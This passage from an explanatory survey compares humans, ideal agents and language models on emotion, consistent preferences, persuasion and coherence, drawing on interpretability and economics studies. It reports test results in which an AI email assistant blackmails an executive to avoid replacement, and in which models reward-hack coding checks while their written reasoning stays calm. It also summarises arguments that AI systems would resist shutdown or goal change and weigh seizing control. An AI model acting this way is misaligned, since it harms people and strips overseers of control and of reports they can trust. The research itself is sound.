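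In a 2005 experiment, Baba Shiv, Bechara, Damasio and others tested whether such calm could be profitable. Each participant received $20 and played 20 rounds. In each round, she could keep $1 or bet it on a coin toss that returned $2.50 for a win and nothing for a loss. A bet returned 0.5 × $2.50 = $1.25 on average, so betting in every round would make the most money on average. A participant who did this had only about a 13% chance of finishing with less than $20.

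The researchers compared 15 patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion with 19 healthy people and seven patients with brain damage elsewhere. The last column below shows what each group would earn with average luck, given how often it invested.

| Group | Rounds invested | Average final amount | With average luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to emotion-related areas | 84% | $25.70 | about $24.20 |
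| Healthy | 58% | $22.80 | about $22.90 |
| Damage elsewhere | 61% | $20.07 | about $23.00 |

The first group made the most money partly through luck, but they also made better choices. The healthy players became more reluctant to invest after a loss, although earlier tosses don't affect later ones. Someone who dislikes risk can refuse all 20 bets without being inconsistent, but refusing one because the last toss went badly is much harder to justify.

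A reduced response to losses is useful in the investment game but very harmful in the Iowa task, where losses are a reason to change decks. No level of emotional sensitivity suits both games. Gigerenzer's point about heuristics seems to apply to feelings too, since whether a feeling helps depends on the environment.

Dennett draws a similar contrast between HAL and Deep Blue. While Kasparov was attacking its king, Deep Blue calculated that it had time to capture a stray pawn, a risk no human grandmaster would have dared to take. A grandmaster remarked that the machine had no fear. Dennett thinks Deep Blue could manage without "emotional crutches" because chess is a narrow world that it could search very quickly. HAL had to monitor an entire ship, and Dennett pictures its emotion-like states as numerical settings that shift many processes at once and then fade, much as hormones do.

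The brain-damage studies therefore can't settle whether a machine needs emotions. They show what happens when a human brain loses a part it normally relies on, but an engineer may be able to build a machine that does that part's job in another way.

### Emotion vectors in Claude

Large language models provide a different kind of evidence, because an emotional mechanism could develop in them without anyone deliberately adding it. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such a mechanism in Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by their employer, Anthropic. They argue that predicting human writing requires some grasp of emotion, since angry and satisfied customers write different letters. A model that later learns to play a helpful assistant might use the same knowledge to produce the assistant's behaviour.

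As the model reads each token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers chose 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, with a character who felt that emotion. They then recorded the model's activations as it processed the stories, skipping the first 49 tokens, where the emotion might not yet be clear. If $\bar{h}_e$ is the average activation for the stories about emotion $e$, the vector for that emotion is

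$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar{h}_{e'}$$

The subtraction removed whatever all the stories shared, such as a character and a plot. The researchers also removed patterns prominent in emotionally neutral text.

To check that the vectors tracked meaning and not just emotional words, the researchers changed one number in a message. In the original message, a user said he felt great after taking 1,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for help getting more. When they raised the dose to 8,000 milligrams, which is life-threatening, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers, although the user still sounded cheerful.

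### Preferences, blackmail and cheating

Sofroniew and colleagues next asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities and converted the results into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.71. The correlation for the "hostile" vector was −0.74.

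A correlation might only mean that pleasant activities are described in pleasant words. The researchers therefore steered the model by adding a vector to its activations as it read half of the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the Elo scale used in chess, those changes would move an activity from being chosen 50% of the time to about 77% and 15%, respectively. Across 35 vectors, the size of the effect closely followed the original correlation.

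Steering also changed how the model behaved under pressure. In one test, it played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and found material it could use to blackmail the executive responsible. An early version of the model did so 22% of the time. Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the rate to 72%, while steering the opposite way reduced it to 0%.

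In another set of tests, researchers gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. It could still pass the automatic checks by writing code that exploited them, which is called reward hacking. Steering with "desperate" raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%, and "calm" lowered it. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes one such task without steering. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failed attempt, peaked as the model considered cheating, and subsided once the shortcut passed the checks. This looks a little like Simon's rule for leaving a task when every known method has failed, except that the model switched to a dishonest method.

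Moderate steering with "angry" increased blackmail, but strong steering made the model reveal the executive's affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail, perhaps because the model hesitated less.

The effect was not always visible in the model's writing. When the researchers reduced "calm", the model cheated with outbursts in capital letters. When they increased "desperate", cheating rose by just as much, but the model's written reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical, which made its tone as misleading as HAL's calm voice.

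The steering experiments show that these vectors can change what the model does, but not how often they do so in ordinary use, because the researchers set the activations artificially. Anthropic notes that the released version of Sonnet 4.5 rarely resorts to blackmail.

### Are these functional emotions?

Sofroniew and colleagues call the patterns "functional emotions", meaning that an internal representation of an emotion makes the model act somewhat as a person with that emotion would. They don't claim that Claude feels anything. They also found no emotional state that persists in the model's activity as a mood does in a person. The vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the current or next few words. If Claude writes a story about a grieving widow, they track her grief and may return to tracking the assistant's own reactions when the story ends. But the model can look back at earlier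 text, so it could keep track of an emotion without representing it continuously.

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think the term is too strong. They would not require an emotion to involve a body or conscious feelings, but they do expect it to involve interpreting a situation flexibly and then reorganising how the mind works. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts for a while. In their view, Claude's vectors only change what it is likely to write, as any other feature of the context would.

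They also object that nothing in the brain resembles a single fixed pattern for each emotion. Brain-imaging studies have not found a consistent signature for fear or anger, and the patterns vary between people and occasions. This objection seems weaker, because a stable representation of fear can still respond flexibly to events, as the "terrified" representation did when only the dose changed. Also, a study of one model can't show how much such patterns vary between models.

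Their point about processing is more serious. The network performs the same fixed sequence of operations for every token, whatever the emotion, so it can't speed up as a frightened person does. But it can still give some parts of a text more weight than others. Goldenberg and Gross offer no measurements of whether "desperate" changes that weighting. Researchers could test this by steering the model and checking whether it neglects information unrelated to the threat. Until someone does, the vectors are control signals in the modest sense that they change the model's priorities, but it remains unclear whether they act as the interrupt Simon described.

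The forum post *When emotion descriptors fail* also warns that human metaphors may sometimes mislead researchers about what the vectors do. The label "desperate" comes from the stories researchers used to find the vector. It predicted cheating well, but it might also suggest things about Claude that nobody has observed.

### A mind with no joy or pain

None of these experiments measures felt experience. Sloman thinks that feeling an emotion requires extra machinery for self-monitoring, and that nausea or being startled would also require a real or simulated body. He doesn't think a machine would need one to be excited about a mathematical discovery or disappointed when the proof fails. His hypothesis is about design and doesn't provide a test for whether a particular machine feels anything.

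The philosopher David Chalmers argues that a mind without such feelings, or even the ability to suffer, could still matter morally. In *Reality+* (2022), he imagines Vulcans more extreme than Spock, who are conscious but never feel pleasure, pain or any other emotion. They see colours, follow arguments and may have intellectual or moral goals. They could be perfectly rational, and they could have Simon's alarms without feeling fear. Chalmers says it would be monstrous to kill one of them to save an hour on the way to work. Philosophers who base moral status on suffering and enjoyment reply that nothing can go well or badly for such a being from its own point of view, even if it has plans.

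## Are today's AI systems more like Vulcans or like people?

Large language models (LLMs) don't fit either picture well. They learn from human writing, so they pick up a lot about how people talk, argue and feel, whereas Vulcans, as popularly imagined, start from logic and find people baffling. LLMs that reason before they answer treat simple gambles more like a perfectly rational agent would than people usually do. But LLMs also make mistakes that would look strange in a Vulcan and extreme in a person, such as reversing almost an entire moral ranking because the options swapped places.

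| | Ideal agent | Person | LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of goals | Taken as given | Biology, upbringing and experience | Human text, then the developers' training and the user's instructions |
| Memory | Unlimited | About four chunks in mind at once, plus long-term memory | What it absorbed in training, plus the text of the current conversation |
| Learning | Draws every conclusion the evidence supports | Learns from little data, with strong inductive biases | Learns from far more text than a person could read |
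| Speed | Thinks in no time | About 10 bits a second | Writes hundreds of words in seconds |
| Consistency | Complete | Ranks options fairly consistently, but wording can change the choice | Good on simple choices about money, much worse on moral ones |
| Typical errors | False beliefs when the evidence misleads | Shortcuts that misfire, such as anchoring | Choosing an option for its label or position |

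### Learning from millions of authors

Fictional robots usually start with logic and acquire human traits late, if at all. LLMs develop in the opposite order, learning from text full of quarrels, jokes and advice before developers train them to reason step by step.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) points out that this text comes from millions of people with incompatible values. The people who later rate the model's answers may also apply different values to the same comparison. The paper calls the result a "parliament of thoughts", a collection of perspectives whose weighted sum produces each answer. Spock, by contrast, has one set of principles. The parliament is a hypothesis about how LLMs behave, and the paper doesn't claim to have found separate perspectives inside the network.

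### A small workspace

Some of what researchers have found inside an LLM resembles a human mind. According to global workspace theory, many specialised systems in the brain work unconsciously and in parallel. Information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a small shared workspace that the other systems can read. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* credits the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux with developing and testing the version of the theory that inspired its research.

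Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude. For each word in Claude's vocabulary, they found the internal pattern that makes Claude more likely to say that word, immediately or later. They averaged the effect over 1,000 texts to pick out patterns that Claude could put into words in many situations. They call the collection of these patterns the J-space.

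The researchers tested whether Claude uses the patterns by swapping one for another while it worked. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Claude has to think of a spider, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, Claude answered 6 instead of 8. Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency, so several processes must use the same pattern.

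At any moment the J-space contains a few dozen concepts and makes up under 10% of Claude's internal activity. When the researchers removed its contents, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. In another test, they gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then named the language as French but still continued the passage in perfect Spanish when asked.

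This looks much more like a person than an ideal agent. People can also speak grammatically without thinking about grammar, but they have to concentrate on a difficult problem. An ideal agent would have no such division, because it could use everything it knew in every decision. Also, when the researchers told Claude not to think about something, the concept became more active than if they had never mentioned it, as happens with people.

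Claude also differs clearly from the brain, where the workspace depends on signals that circulate between regions. In Claude, the broadcasting happens in a single pass through its layers. The method finds only concepts that match a single token, so it probably misses part of the structure. Because the researchers searched for patterns that Claude could put into words, its ability to report them is unsurprising. The stronger evidence is that the same patterns were necessary for reasoning. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write that the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions, when they discussed it with Anthropic. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has any experiences.

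### Testing the four axioms

The J-space shows how an LLM organises some of its thinking, but not whether its choices are rational. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of LLMs on the four axioms behind expected utility.

- **Completeness.** They asked for a choice between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, then asked again with the options in the opposite order. A model failed if it changed its choice or couldn't decide.
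- **Transitivity.** They asked about all three pairs from a set of three options and looked for preferences that went in circles.
- **Continuity.** They offered $20 for certain or a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points. A consistent model should switch to the gamble once and never switch back.
- **Independence.** They checked whether a model that preferred one option to another still did so after they mixed the same third option into both.

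Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered immediately, across developers and model sizes. In the tests of continuity and independence, though, the researchers told the models to maximise their money. A model given that instruction can pass by doing the arithmetic correctly, so these two tests give little evidence of whether it has stable preferences of its own.

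The researchers gave no such instruction when they studied gambles more closely, mainly with Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A typical choice would be between $50 for certain and a 40% chance of $131, which is worth 0.4 × $131 = $52.40 on average. With reasoning switched on, the model nearly always took the gamble when its average value was higher than the sure amount and refused it when the average was lower. It treated a 40% chance as 40% and showed little sign of the human tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains.

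Expected utility theory allows this but does not require it, although Tak and colleagues describe it as what the theory prescribes. Someone who values the first $50 more than the next $50 can turn down the gamble and still satisfy every axiom. Reasoning moved the model towards a utility function in which every dollar counts the same. That may be the expected approach in mathematics exercises, which make up many of the problems used to train reasoning models.

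### Some very odd preferences

The same model's preferences resembled neither the ideal agent's nor most people's. People usually demand more money to give up an object than they would pay to get it, but Qwen3-4B named lower prices as a seller than as a buyer. If it traded at such prices, someone could sell it a mug for $10, buy it back for $8 and repeat, as the dean did with his three contracts. Tak and colleagues suggest that training it to be helpful may have taught it to name prices that seem fair to the other person.

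The model also made the strange choice of requiring less extra money for a long wait than for a short one, although a larger version did not. When it had to choose between a bet with a known 50% chance and an otherwise similar bet with unknown odds, it almost always took the known one. Many people also prefer known odds, but less strongly.

A model's final answer can also contradict its written reasoning. In one example, the larger model, Qwen3-8B, had to choose between receiving $20 and $30. It wrote at length that an AI can't receive money, raised the possibility that the question was a trick, and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent". It then chose the $30, which was a sensible answer but not the one its reasoning had reached.

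### Borrowed fear

Tak and colleagues also tested whether emotions would change a model's gambles, as they do in people. Fear generally makes people avoid risks, while anger makes them take more. To induce an emotion, the researchers either prompted the model to act as a person with that emotion or added an emotion vector to its internal activity, much as the researchers at Anthropic did with Claude.

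Prompting Qwen3-4B with even mild fear stopped it from gambling at all, however good the odds. Prompting it with anger made it accept gambles worth less than the sure amount. The vectors had smaller effects that looked more human. A model with added fear took fewer gambles overall, but was still more likely to take one that paid better.

The written reasoning suggests why the two methods differed. After the fear prompt, the model reasoned calmly about what the user wanted a frightened person to do, and sometimes chose the safe option for that reason, which is closer to acting than to being afraid. The fear vector changed the reasoning itself. In one strong case, a model choosing between $100 today and $105 tomorrow repeatedly wrote that it was shaking and no longer understood the question.

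Both methods made the models only slightly less consistent with the axioms. They mostly changed which risks a model would accept, whereas a true Vulcan would have accepted the same risks either way. This is a practical weakness for a company that uses an LLM to make decisions, because a few words about feelings in a prompt can change the choice even when the facts are the same. Reasoning does not protect against this, since Tak and colleagues found that models can use their reasoning to justify the emotion.

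### The same portfolio twice

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, studied what LLMs choose when they have no chance to reason. Twelve models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, had to choose between two investment portfolios by answering with a single letter. One portfolio might have an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the other 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The standard deviation measures how much the return varies, and so how risky the portfolio is.

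Every model preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk whenever one was available. Their preferences also rarely went in circles. On a scale where 1 means no circles, scores ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1 for four models.

The failures appeared when the researchers changed details that should not matter. In one test, options A and B were the same portfolio, so an unbiased model should choose each letter half the time. Most of the models nearly always chose the same letter. Buchanan and Foster argue that this bias does no economic harm, because the investor gets the same portfolio either way. The bias could do harm when two options differ slightly, since the letter might then outweigh a small real advantage.

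In another test, the researchers added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than both of the others, so it should not have affected the choice between them. Yet it changed the odds for every model. Both Claude models scored about 0.5, which corresponds to a roughly threefold change in the odds. For example, a model that had favoured A over B by two to one might favour it by six to one after the third portfolio was added. The addition usually did not change which of the original two a model preferred.

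All 12 models disliked risk, which seems to conflict with the reasoning model that counted every dollar equally. The tests differed in two ways, though. These models answered without reasoning, and they were choosing an annual portfolio, a subject on which human writers often advise caution. Some models were much more cautious than others. Buchanan and Foster summarise each one with the formula

$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

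where $\mu$ is the expected return, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\beta$ measures the dislike of risk. Suppose the choice is between a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 9% return with a standard deviation of 30%. For Qwen3-8B, with a $\beta$ of 0.0031, the safer portfolio is worth 4.6 and the riskier one 6.0. For Ministral 3, with a $\beta$ of 0.0114, they are worth 3.6 and −2.2. An investor who didn't say how much risk she wanted would get a different portfolio from each model.

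Developers can change an LLM's attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster retrained a small Llama model towards two levels of risk aversion, one close to zero, and its choices closely matched both targets. Nobody can adjust a person's attitude to risk so precisely. In this respect an LLM is like the ideal agent, whose goals come from outside and could be almost anything.

### One ranking, several or none?

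A model could have consistent preferences about money without having a consistent set of values. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) makes the broader claim that LLMs appear to form increasingly coherent value structures as they become more capable. The researchers had LLMs choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility to each outcome, treating inconsistent choices as random noise. Greater coherence would bring LLMs closer to the ideal agent, although nobody had given them a utility function.

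Chawla and colleagues later questioned whether a single set of utilities is the right description of a model's preferences. They asked seven models to compare 50 items on each of four subjects: which of two jokes was funnier, which city was larger, which isotope had the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. They used four wordings of each question and presented every pair in both orders.

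Suppose a model had one ranking plus random noise, and it chose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. It would then have to choose A over C at least 70% of the time, because the gap between A and C is larger than either of the other gaps. The models broke this rule far more often than noise could explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same. One of them, GPT-OSS 20B, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

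The parliament of thoughts offers an explanation. Imagine three perspectives with equal weight, each of which has a perfectly consistent ranking.

| Perspective | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A, then B, then C | A | B | A |
| Prefers B, then C, then A | B | B | C |
| Prefers C, then A, then B | A | C | C |
| **Majority** | **A** | **B** | **C** |

The majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so its preferences are circular even though no single perspective's are. Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures of this kind and found they often predicted new choices better than a single ranking. For the car dilemmas, the estimated number of rankings ranged from one for Gemma 4 to nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B. It was between two and three for the human participants, who were many different people.

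Some of the results are hard to explain as a clash of values. It took nearly five rankings to fit OLMo 3's choices about city sizes, although only one ranking is correct. The model may have been switching between rough ways of guessing. Gemma 4's choices about the car also broke the rule for a single noisy ranking, but the fitted mixture gave all its weight to one ranking, so something other than a mixture must explain why the rule was broken.

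In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful about the mixture. They showed five LLMs, including GPT-5.2, Gemini and Grok, pairs of briefly described wrongs and asked which was morally worse. The wrongs violated values such as care, loyalty and sanctity. Each model saw 12 sets (six levels of severity, each in two orders), for a total of 60.

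| Test | Sets that passed |
|---|---|
| The more frequent choice in every pair fits one ranking | 36 of 60 |
| At least 90% of the choices in every pair fit one ranking | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of consistent rankings could produce the choices | 13 of 60 |

Fewer sets fit a mixture of rankings than fit a single ranking because the single-ranking test considers only which option the model chooses more often, not how much more often. Suppose a model chooses A over B 95% of the time, B over C 95% of the time and A over C only 55% of the time. Its more frequent choices fit the ranking A, B, C. But any consistent ranking can include at most two of the preferences "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so in a mixture their probabilities can't add up to more than 200%. This model's probabilities add up to 95 + 95 + 45 = 235%, so no mixture can produce them.

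The two papers don't flatly contradict each other, because a mixture can predict choices better than a single ranking and still fit them badly. The papers also tested different models on different questions. Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off, so their results may not apply to models that think before they answer.

Most worryingly, swapping the order of the two descriptions in every pair changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 cases. One of Grok's rankings was almost completely reversed. People are also sensitive to order in moral problems, but earlier experiments found that human choices, including moral ones, generally fit consistent rankings.

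An average is a fair summary of many answers, but it can hide these inconsistencies, and a user usually gets only one answer. When Wasson and colleagues combined each model's 12 sets, four of the five models seemed to share nearly the same sensible ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. For at least three of the four, this ranking matched none of the model's individual sets. Buchanan and Foster also averaged over both orders before they checked for circular preferences, so their high scores may overstate how consistent a model is when it is asked each question only once.

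### Preferences that do not motivate

Even a stable ranking may not affect what an LLM does. Mazeika and colleagues had found some unwelcome preferences, such as valuing the lives of people from some countries above others, and models that secretly worked towards these would be dangerous. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether LLMs would work harder for the outcomes they appeared to prefer.

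The researchers first had seven models choose between outcomes in four areas, including policies and the number of lives saved in different countries. The fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94% of the choices that the researchers had held back. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations. The prompt included a promise that if the work won a competition, the sponsor would pay for a particular outcome, which the model had ranked high in some cases and low in others. Other LLMs judged the work without seeing the promise.

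| Change to the prompt | How often the judges preferred the changed version |
|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An instruction to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in describing the model | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The first result is no better than chance. That alone would not prove much, because an ideal agent might do its best for both outcomes if extra effort had no downside. But the models were not doing their best, since a simple instruction to try harder improved their work. An ideal agent's utilities govern all its choices, including how hard to work, whereas the utilities that predicted these models' stated choices had no detectable effect on their effort.

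Outcomes did sometimes matter, because the models did worse work for sponsors with harmful aims. The researchers chose aims that developers had probably trained the models to oppose. This suggests that training can give a model aversions that affect its work, even if its answers to a questionnaire do not. The experiment covered only short writing tasks, and a model acting on its own for days might behave differently.

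### Winning arguments

If LLMs were like Vulcans, they should be bad at persuading people. Spock's display of force failed because he ignored what he knew about anger. An LLM's training data at least includes a great many arguments, apologies and sales pitches.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading LLMs with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human, and then rated it again. The human persuaders, who could win up to £1,000, included debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and prepared in advance.

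| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The shifts are measured relative to a chat about an unrelated topic. During the coaching, the debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their results improved too little to rule out chance.

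The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost immediately, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, and the number of claims predicted very well how far opinions moved.

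The experiments partly support Spock's style of argument. Human persuaders who relied more on stories, shared values or sympathetic questions did no better than those who relied on facts. But inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up. A perfectly rational listener would have given each claim only as much weight as its evidence deserved. The results therefore also reflect the limits of the listeners, who had no time to check 37 claims.

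In the last experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI competed against canvassers from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. These ratings don't fit the image of a cold logic machine, though they may partly reflect a general feeling that the AI had convinced them.

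The AI's advantage is narrower than it appears from these numbers. All the conversations were in writing, so the canvassers couldn't use their voices or faces, and the participants were strangers taking part in a paid study. When the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinion had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

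## Do more capable AI systems become more consistent?

The LLMs of 2025 and 2026 choose fairly consistently between gambles and much less consistently between moral wrongs. Some researchers expect such inconsistencies to disappear as AI improves, because inconsistency is wasteful. Others expect them to grow, since people are smarter than other animals but seem less single-minded. One group tested these predictions on real models in 2025 and published the results in 2026, but critics dispute whether it measured the right kind of consistency.

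### Why waste might disappear

Omohundro (2008) argued that an AI system that can improve itself will tend to clarify its goals, represent them as a utility function and act roughly like the rational agent of economics. One reason is that goals can conflict. The text of his talk, *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), gives the example of a program with two goals, playing chess and playing checkers, that must decide how much weight to give each.

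Suppose the program gives up three games of checkers for one more game of chess on Monday, then gives up one game of chess for one more game of checkers on Tuesday. It ends up playing the same amount of chess but two fewer games of checkers than if it had refused both trades. If it had a fixed exchange rate, with a game of chess always worth two of checkers, it would refuse both. A utility function sets such rates for everything an agent cares about.

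Eliezer Yudkowsky argues along similar lines. The reasoning is related to the money pumps, but there is no cunning trader, because the program loses the games through its own choices. Training could remove this waste, since developers who reward a system for playing more games will strengthen whatever habits avoid such losses, even if they never think about consistency. A system that can inspect and change itself could also find and repair the fault.

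Omohundro then argued that such a system could achieve almost any goal more easily if it kept running, kept the same goal and had plenty of resources. A chess program can't play while it is switched off. If someone changes it to prefer checkers, it will play less chess, so the change would work against its current goal. With more computers, it could play more games at once. Bostrom later used the term instrumental convergence for the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. There are exceptions, such as the systems Omohundro discussed that would have reason to change their own utility functions. Similarly, a program whose goal is to shut down at noon has no reason to keep running after that.

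Instrumental convergence doesn't require perfect consistency. A person with muddled goals can still find uses for money, and so could an AI system. But wanting resources doesn't always make it sensible to fight for them. Shulman (2010) argued in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that a system has less motive for conflict when it is unsure of winning. If seizing control is worth 100 to the system, failing is worth 0 and cooperating is worth 40, it should cooperate unless its chance of success is above 40%.

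### How strong is the pressure?

Katja Grace accepts that the argument implies some pressure towards consistent goals, but she doubts anyone has shown that the pressure is strong enough to matter. How quickly it would change a particular system and how consistent a system would have to be before it became dangerous are both empirical questions.

Fixing inconsistency also takes resources. Suppose inconsistent choices waste 5 of every 100 hours of a system's computing time, and finding and fixing the cause would take 8 hours. On a 100-hour job, the repair would take 3 hours more than it saves. Over 1,000 hours, it would save a net 42 hours. The pressure to become consistent should therefore be stronger on systems that run for a long time, or that can pass a repair on to thousands of copies, than on a person.

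Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines the version of the argument that relies on money pumps. In a summary of the paper, Harris divides that version into three claims, all of which Bales disputes:

- AI will avoid exploitation.
- Avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility.
- We can predict the behaviour of an agent that maximises expected utility.

Reasons for doubt are easy to find. A system might be vulnerable to a series of losing trades that nobody ever offers it, so neither training nor experience would expose the weakness. Thornley's rule protects an agent with incomplete preferences from sure losses without making it a utility maximiser. Shah's twitching robot maximises a utility function perfectly, but knowing this doesn't help anyone predict its next twitch.

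### The hot-mess hypothesis

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher then at Google, proposed the hot mess theory of intelligence, which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He called behaviour coherent if it makes sense as the pursuit of a single, well-defined goal. People seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they pursue conflicting goals and sabotage their own plans. When LLMs do something unexpected, they are rarely following some other clear goal, and slightly rewording the prompt may change the result. He also argued that complex systems are harder to direct toward a single goal than simple systems are.

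To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had worked in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed well-known people, other organisms, human institutions and machine-learning models, 60 entities in all. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He didn't tell them his hypothesis and shuffled the list for each person.

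The living creatures that one group ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent by the other group, and the same was true of organisations and machine-learning models. The models were ranked as far less coherent than living creatures of the same intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that evolution might explain the gap, because it preserves extra intelligence only in animals that use it to survive and reproduce.

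Sohl-Dickstein's survey is weak evidence, and he presented it as a pilot. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because he had explained the word in three ways. One reader commenting on a forum post by RobertM (2026), *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, noted that two of these explanations suggest having a simple goal, while the third is about not undermining oneself. A thermostat has a simpler goal than Google, but that doesn't mean Google undermines itself. Sohl-Dickstein also suggested that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones and only look less so because people understand fewer of their actions.

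Even if the hypothesis is true, capable systems may still be dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 that uses 80% of it coherently has an effectiveness of 8, while one with a capability of 100 that uses 30% coherently has an effectiveness of 30. In *Notes on “the hot mess theory of AI misalignment”*, Jakub prefers to ask how much influence a system has on its environment, since too much influence in the wrong direction could kill people even if the system's goals are incoherent.

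### Splitting an error in two

Sohl-Dickstein later helped to replace the raters' opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave AI models the same task many times and split their errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how widely its answers spread around their average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, so it runs from 0 to 1.

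| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2, −2, 2, −2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 3, 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

If the correct answer is 0, a model that always answers 2 makes the same mistake each time, as a system with the wrong goal might. A model that alternates between 2 and −2 is wrong by the same amount, but its errors average to zero. Hägele and colleagues compare such inconsistent failures to industrial accidents.

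The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, usually with at least 30 attempts at each task. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They used a version of the formula that works with probabilities for the multiple-choice questions, and recorded which automated tests each software repair passed.

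### Longer reasoning and larger models

The clearest result was that variance made up a larger share of models' errors when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty could explain this, because harder questions usually need more reasoning. The researchers therefore also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but had much higher error-incoherence.

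A larger thinking budget had the opposite effect, slightly lowering error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger budget helps models backtrack and correct themselves. When an attempt runs long with no change in the budget, the model may instead have lost its way.

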